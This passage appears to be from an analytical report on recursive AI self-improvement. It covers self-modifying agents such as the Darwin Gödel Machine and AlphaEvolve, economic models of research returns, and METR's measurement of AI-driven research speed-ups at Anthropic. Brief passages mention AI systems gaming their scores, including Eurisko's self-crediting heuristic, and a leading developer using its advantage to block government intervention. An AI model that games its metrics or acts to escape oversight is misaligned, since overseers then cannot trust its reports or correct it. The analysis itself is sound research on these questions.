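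Testing also avoids Yampolskiy's objection that a system may be too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. The Darwin Gödel Machine only has to find changes that raise its score, whether or not it understands why they work. But this makes his worry about hidden faults more serious. A fault that does not affect the score can survive from one version to the next, and such faults may build up until something breaks.

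The language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed. The machine got better at using a model that a company had already trained, but its best agents still did worse than the leading commercial ones. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and her colleagues thought a later version might rewrite the program that trains the model, but they left this out because of the computing it would need.

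### Improving the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself because it was tested on programming, the same skill it used to modify itself. If it had been tested on writing poetry instead, getting better at the tests would not have made it better at editing its own code. The machine also relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, for choosing what each agent would work on.

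Several later systems address these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further by combining the code that does the task and the code that makes the changes in a single program that can edit both.

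One of the system's tests outside programming was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. The best evolved agents typically scored 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a reviewer program that people had designed, but part of their gain over the first agent came from learning the format.

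Another experiment tested whether the system had learned anything general about making improvements. The researchers froze the change-making code that had evolved on paper reviews and robot training, and gave it 50 rounds to build an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Its agents typically agreed with human graders 63 per cent of the time, while agents built by the original change-making code scored zero. Transferring only the code that did the earlier tasks gave 10 per cent.

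While rewriting itself, the program had added code to record scores and save notes for later versions. According to one note, an attempt to correct an overly harsh reviewer had gone too far, since the revised reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers.

The advantage shrank when the search ran for longer. After 200 rounds in which the change-making code could still be modified, agents that started with the transferred code scored 64 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for those that started from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. The system also gained much less when it began with a good program. It raised a human-designed grader's score on the full set of Olympiad solutions from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. The smaller gain is consistent with diminishing returns, though some slowing was inevitable because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that their results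 do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

Google DeepMind has used a similar search on the software and chips that its AI depends on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs become material for the next round. The system also keeps some variety among these programs so that it does not settle on one approach too early. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language models do not learn from the search.

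AlphaEvolve has slightly shortened the training of Google's Gemini models, which it relies on, though it does not rewrite itself. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23 per cent, which cut training time by 1 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

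By Amdahl's law, the first two figures imply that the improved code took up about 5 per cent of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made that code infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter. Google would need 69 successive reductions of 1 per cent to halve the training time, and the later ones would probably be harder to find.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists further results from the following year. The system proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent. Google reported all these figures itself, in a list of successes. Some of the gains also take time to arrive, because a better circuit cannot speed up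 AI until the chip is manufactured.

No developer has sole control of the method. The code for the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* is public, and programmers outside Google have written an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. To gain a lasting lead from self-improvement, a company or machine would need something harder for rivals to copy, such as a better language model or many more chips.

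### Whether AI research has a score to climb

All the systems that worked had an automatic way to score results. Eurisko had simulated battles, the Darwin Gödel Machine had programming tests, and AlphaEvolve has an evaluator for each problem. This lets a machine try thousands of changes and keep the few that help without waiting for a person to judge them. To improve AI in general, a machine would need a score for general ability, and people disagree about whether such a score exists.

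The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argued in a November 2026 essay that AI research has plenty of measures a computer can check. Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". In her view, most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas into exact measures that a system cannot game, and finding the data and practice tasks to go with them. She thought Patel had avoided this problem by assuming that AI would automate the data too.

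Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered with examples of tests: how well a model predicts text withheld from its training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that methods developed for a narrow score often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at producing text and images.

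On data, Patel cited a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Patel argued that this is ordinary machine-learning work that needs no expertise in other fields, so AI could take it over.

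Some of his examples support Wu. A library that ended in 1700 would contain neither the laws of electromagnetism nor the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, both of which mattered to Einstein. A model that failed the test might reason poorly or lack the evidence, and somebody would have to work out which. Testing how well a model predicts unseen text has a similar weakness. A developer can improve the score by training on text that resembles the test, so the result depends on who chose the test and why.

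The transformer supports Patel, but many other changes that raise a narrow score have no wider benefit. Researchers find out which changes help more widely by trying them on other tasks. A machine could do the same if it had a broad enough set of tests. People would still have to write those tests at first, and replace them as the machine learned to exploit them. Lenat easily spotted Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic once he looked, but a more capable system might game its score in ways that people could not recognise.

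Patel said that current AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. However, he argued that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, and that AI which excelled only at AI research could produce as much progress again within a year. Wu's objection is strongest against the one-year timeline, because tests for skills like video editing depend on human judgement, which is slow to collect.

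### Learning without leaving the computer

Heylighen raised a more basic objection in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that developing AI inside a simulated world, cut off from the real one, could reduce the danger. Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence could not develop in a closed system, because a mind becomes intelligent by constantly acting in the world, seeing what happens and correcting its mistakes. A machine that only rearranged its own code would get no such feedback. He expected superhuman intelligence to arise from a network of people and machines, which he called the global brain.

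This is a good objection to a machine that improves itself by reasoning alone, but the successful programs all ran experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have deduced that a new editing tool would help, so it built one and tested it on real software bugs. A closed system can learn a great deal about software this way, because the part of the world that matters for software is inside the computer.

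The objection still has force outside software. The robots in *Hyperagents* walked in a physics simulator, so the agents could learn only what the simulator's programmers had built into it. If the simulator had modelled friction incorrectly, self-improvement could not have corrected the error. To get better at chemistry or politics, a machine would need access to laboratories or people, and would then face the same delays as everyone else. However, the transfer to Olympiad grading suggests that some search skills carry over between fields, so a machine might make better use of real experiments after practising on simulated ones.

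Yampolskiy reports an argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money from useful work and buy improved hardware and software than to develop its own. A single machine working alone on its own design would be competing with companies like Intel.

### Mahoney's bound

Another objection holds that self-rewriting adds almost no information. Yampolskiy describes a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about a sequence of programs, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, in which each program writes the next and each is better than the last at reaching a fixed goal. To describe the *n*th program, nobody has to write out its code. It is enough to give the first program and the number *n*, with an instruction to keep running each program to get the next. Since *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits to write down,

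*K*(*P*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + log₂ *n* + *c*, approximately.

Here *K*(*P*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *P*, and *c* is the fixed length of the instruction. After a million rewrites, the right-hand side has grown by only about 20 bits, which is less than the size of three typed characters. Yampolskiy concluded that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

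The bound assumes that the programs receive no outside input. If one reads a test result or a measurement, the description must also include that data, and a single photograph can add millions of bits. Mahoney's proof is therefore an exact version of the objection to closed systems, and the same reply applies.

Even for a closed system, the bound limits the length of a description, not the usefulness of what it describes. "List every possible proof in order of length, and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis" is a very short description of a proof. But a computer that followed it would never finish in practice, whereas the 17 million lines that Alpöge and Claude produced can be checked in half an hour. In Mahoney's sense, those lines add almost nothing to the axioms of mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero likewise began with little more than the rules of chess and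 became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules already determine the best move in every position, but working it out takes computation, which the formula does not measure.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a program able to write a more intelligent successor must already be as capable as that successor, because writing the successor can count as one step in solving a problem. The same reasoning would imply that a schoolchild who will become a surgeon can already remove an appendix. The argument works only if capability means what a system could do given unlimited time. The outcome of a struggle with people would depend on what the machine could do by a particular date, and that depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes.

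## Economic models of an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have since modeled his argument mathematically, and in many of their models no explosion occurs.

Bostrom modeled the rate at which intelligence grows as effort divided by recalcitrance (resistance to improvement). Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like money at a fixed rate of interest.

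Benthall objected that recalcitrance may rise, because a system would probably make the easiest improvements first. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out. The system then gains the same amount every year, going from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 instead of 2, 4 and 8. Benthall did not consider this decisive, since he had shown only that recalcitrance could rise.

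Even in Bostrom's version with constant recalcitrance, each doubling of intelligence takes as long as the last, so the growth isn't an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Doublings would speed up only if recalcitrance fell or effort grew faster than intelligence. Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities, so nobody could measure which case was true.

### A growth model with AI researchers

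Economists avoid the problem of units by modelling software efficiency, which doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

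The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while a lower value means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is higher, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

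In most industries, the product does not do the research. But if AI systems can replace human researchers, a company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many of them on the same chips. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of software efficiency becomes

(1/*A*) · dA/dt = *k* · *A*^(λ−β),

where *k* is another constant. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, have to exceed 1. In words, a doubling of cumulative research effort has to produce more than one doubling of software efficiency.

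Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years | 164 years |

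In the first case, all the doublings fit within about 7.7 years, however many there are. In the last case, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

Over a shorter period, it matters less whether *r* is just above or just below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes 8.7 years when *r* is 1.05 and 11.8 years when it is 0.95. The starting speed can matter more. If automation cut the first doubling to five weeks, a thousandfold gain would take about two and a half years even with an *r* of 0.8. An AI company could therefore make very rapid progress for a while without an intelligence explosion.

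Some limit would stop software efficiency from becoming infinite after 7.7 years, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this limit is far away. By its very rough estimate, language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, and the true limit is probably well beyond the brain's efficiency, according to the essay.

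In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gave another reason why growth could not become infinite. The equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but somebody has to train, test and install a new system first. Ord proved that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round has a minimum time, growth can keep accelerating, but it never reaches infinity. In the table's first case, doublings take six months after a 32-fold gain. If a new model still took six months to build, the equation would be misleading from about that point.

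Ord also pointed out that the model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. He thought it might therefore be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are one of the main objections in the philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, but the history of research suggests that good ideas get harder to find. In a standard example, maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

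The best reply uses the same figures. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, but an explosion requires only that they get harder slowly enough. The example shows that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is likely, because AI software may have a much lower *r* than chips.

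Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a more recent analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But rising costs show only that β is above 0, and whether an explosion happens depends on whether β is above λ.

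Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord's paper contains a reply, though he was not writing about Thorstad. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every extra 200 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by about three, so the same chess progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much a further gain would help in a conflict, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter.

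Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the opposite case from human evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design. Natural selection produced the difference within a few million years, without any obvious increase in selection pressure, yet humans have built cities and rockets while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites. Yudkowsky inferred that returns to better brains did not diminish sharply over that range.

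The best reply is that culture accounts for much of the gap. A person who grew up alone could not build a rocket, and humans had brains of modern size long before anyone built a city. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so small changes could bring large gains in it. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful and have probably made many of the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's example also concerns what a better brain can achieve, while *r* depends on how much research it takes to design one.

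Direct estimates of *r* compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also tripled every year, based on the growth of AI companies' staff and computing power. This makes *r* about 1, which is the threshold.

But the paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth. A 2026 estimate puts the gain at tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, *r* is then about 2.1. Another study, which counted only the first stage of training, found yearly gains of only 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, which imply an *r* of about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different improvements and partly because companies publish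 little about the computing they use.

Some research groups are more confident of high returns. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) modelled the speed and size of such an explosion in more detail. Both papers rely heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so they do not provide independent evidence about *r*.

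### Research that needs more chips

All of these calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. Cunningham and his colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait for results.

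Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as drivers and lorries do. If it is above 1, more of one can fully make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights on labour *L* and experimental computing *E*, research output is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*). If both inputs start at 1 and computing stays at 1, doubling labour raises output to 1.33. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. These results match Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting.

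Dwarkesh Patel, as Noahpinion quotes him, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. If σ is 0.5, replacing every human researcher with one of these would multiply output by only 1.96. The most that extra labour could raise output depends heavily on σ. Unlimited labour could raise output by at most 19 per cent if σ were 0.2, but could multiply it by up to 16 if σ were 0.8. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit.

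Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, labour and computing readily replace each other, so a shortage of chips might not prevent an explosion. In the alternative, σ is about 0, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

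The two models differ in how they count experiments. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing power, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train. In the main model, the company has ten times as much computing for research, while in the alternative it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which model is right depends on how often researchers can learn what they need from small models. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing, and in a later paper with Cunningham they called their findings inconclusive.

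In reply to the bottleneck objection, Eth and Davidson argued that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a model of the same ability with half the computing, so it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. *E* then rises along with *L*, and the limit of 2 disappears. This argument is weaker if researchers have to test ideas on ever larger models.

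Some evidence suggests that they do. The study that found different rates for small and large models implies that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and his colleagues describe an extreme version in which better software stops helping once it gets too far ahead of the computing available for training. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that would work without them.

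AI could also help to supply more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In one, AI improves the design of chips, and in the other, it increases their production. Revenue from AI products can pay for this expansion. But these loops start more slowly because they require new factories and data centres, and other people can block construction. According to Cunningham and his colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

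Human work is another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers, but only better capability reduces the number of tasks that need people. If every kind of task is necessary, progress eventually depends on how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, however many AI researchers there are. The paper leaves out experimental computing, so its results apply only if chips for experiments are not the constraint.

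### Fifteen per cent per point

The growth model describes a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham, an economist at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked with his colleagues whether AI's help is already enough to make progress accelerate by itself. They multiplied three quantities:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency).

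Progress accelerates without extra staff or chips if the product is above 1.

One estimate measures capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With returns to research of about 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep the intelligence explosion going, so each point would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

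Each point seems to have added less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and his colleagues thought the engineers were very probably overestimating, and that the effect on research as a whole would be even smaller, because research also needs computing power. They concluded that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

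The gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. The table shows the results of applying the paper's formula to a smaller productivity gain, from a METR survey of technical workers, and to the higher estimate of efficiency growth. Each figure is the strength of the feedback loop, which must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion to occur.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | If software efficiency triples each year | If it grows tenfold each year |
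|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The strength ranges from far too low to more than enough. The tenfold column may be too high, because research effort could also be growing faster than the formula assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months.

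An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his colleagues expected the effect of each point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than that from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's measurements at Anthropic in November 2026 gave more direct evidence about the speed of research there.

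Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to certain skills. AI systems could get rapidly better at making software efficient, where a computer can score the results, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. It might also be brief. If half of the computing in training goes to steps that AI can't improve, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two.

### Naam's estimate

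In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam gave a more sceptical estimate in a guest post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. He wrote that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he meant strength in the same sense as Cunningham, his estimate corresponds to a value of 0.1 to 0.2. The lowest figure in the table, 0.14, is in this range, so the shortfall could be as large as Naam estimates if AI has made researchers only slightly more productive and software efficiency triples each year.

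Naam argued that AI systems are much worse at real research than their test results suggest. OpenAI reported that its models, working without help, completed 86 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent for tasks of about 15 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview reached the same rate on METR's programming tests for tasks that take people three hours. Naam acknowledged that the two sets of tasks are different, but he thought the gap was too large for this difference alone to explain.

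These figures show that AI systems still need supervision. Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson about what will happen when the systems no longer need it, which the figures do not measure. In the growth model, full automation lets research effort grow in proportion to software efficiency, so the loop's strength becomes equal to *r*, however weak the loop was before. With an *r* of about 1, a measured strength of 0.14 could rise about sevenfold when AI took over the last human tasks, unless chips for experiments became the constraint.

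Naam's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that returns diminish just as severely after full automation. He defended this assumption in a follow-up post in October, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that running more copies of a model helps to solve many problems sooner but soon stops helping with harder ones. In the growth model, this would mean that λ is far below 1. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.8, *r* would be about 0.6 and each doubling would take 23 per cent longer than the last, whereas the same β produces an explosion when λ is 1.

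The evidence on this is thin, and Naam wrote that he had fewer experiments than he would have liked. His distinction may also matter less for AI research than for a single hard problem. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements that researchers can test separately, solving many problems sooner is what a company needs. But if progress requires a few new concepts, a million copies of the same model may all miss them. Naam thought that current methods could not lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

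Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a similar dependence on new ideas. Outside easily checked fields such as mathematics and programming, AI systems need data from people or the world, and they would probably need a new way of learning to get by with much less.

### Six months ahead

A machine can surpass people without an intelligence explosion, because human abilities hardly change from one year to the next. Smith argued on Noahpinion that AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and that nobody counts this progress as an explosion. He expected AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress stayed steady.

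Acceleration matters more for a machine's lead over other machines. Suppose two companies have the same chips and follow the same growth model, but one is six months behind. As before, the leader's first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Leader's advantage in software efficiency at the start | After the leader's thousandfold gain | After its millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 35 times |
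| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.5 times | 1.07 times | 1.01 times |

If *r* is 1.25, a delay that hardly mattered at first lets the leader run 35 times as many AI researchers as its rival on the same chips. Ord warned that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between competitors in this way, making it more likely that one of them takes everything. If *r* is below 1, the rival almost catches up without any special effort.

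The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. But the rival could hire the leader's staff, read its papers or steal its software, and a large improvement is easier to copy than to discover. The rival could also offset some of the gap with more chips. Even in the accelerating case, the leader takes almost a year and a half to go from a thousandfold gain to a millionfold one. That would give a government time to intervene, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent this.

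## How far AI sped up Anthropic's own research in 2026

Estimates of whether an intelligence explosion is possible depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders long had little evidence beyond companies' own claims. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to measure the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct outside measurement so far. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up came from AI.

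### How METR measured the pace

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

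The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included the new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with released models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued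 at its old rate.

The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's own scores are the better guide.

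METR's overall estimate of about 2 is therefore a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal data. Its staff disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Computing, methods and AI

Training with more computing power can produce better models, so METR checked whether this explained the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's figures for training and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic could still have used more computing power every year, but growth at a steady rate would have added roughly the same number of points each year, so it could not have accelerated progress.

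This implies that the rest of Anthropic's research more than doubled in speed. Suppose half of the progress before October 2025 came from extra computing and half from better methods and data. If the total then doubled while computing's contribution stayed the same, the contribution from methods and data must have tripled.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up is much less certain, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without Claude. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in speed, its help alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast.

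### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The fourfold gain that engineers reported came from a March poll of 130 research staff, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

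METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's earlier research had also found that people give unreliable answers to similar surveys.

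Even if every answer were right, the company would speed up much less than its employees. By Amdahl's law, if about 45 per cent of a project's original time went on things other than people's work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, making that work 12 times faster would only double the project's pace.

Researchers disagree about how much staff productivity would have to rise to double Anthropic's overall progress. Anthropic had claimed it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a 40-fold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this, arguing that speeding up human work 40-fold should do far more than double progress. Its guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. If so, a true 12-fold gain should have more than doubled progress, so either the staff were exaggerating or something else was holding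 research back.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

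A calculation shows why that condition matters. If research output is a weighted product of coding and other work, with a weight of one third on coding, then eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the new lines were padding, the gain would be only about 1.6 times.

### Signs of a bottleneck

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because it had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so other researchers cannot tell how thorough the search was.

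The doubling alone does not show whether a shortage of chips for experiments will slow later gains. In the economists' formula, that depends on how easily research work can replace experimental computing (σ). If σ is 0.5 and computing keeps to its earlier trend, 12 times as much research work raises research output by a factor of 1.85, close to the limit of 2. If σ is 1, four times as much work doubles output, and 16 times as much quadruples it.

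METR's result fits either case, so a higher productivity figure in the staff polls could mean less room for further acceleration. If employees really are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, something else is probably holding research back. A fourfold gain would leave more room.

### Help with research and research alone

Human researchers still led most of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

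Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested autonomous research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two open research questions that other researchers had been working on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and the test took place in July, before most of the new models in METR's assessment had finished training. Still, the result is consistent with what Anthropic's staff described. If agents can build and run an experiment but people have to decide whether it answers the question, the time people need to decide will eventually limit how fast research can go.

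Anthropic's figures suggest that this division of labour is changing quickly. The company reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated the company's data. On that trend, Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

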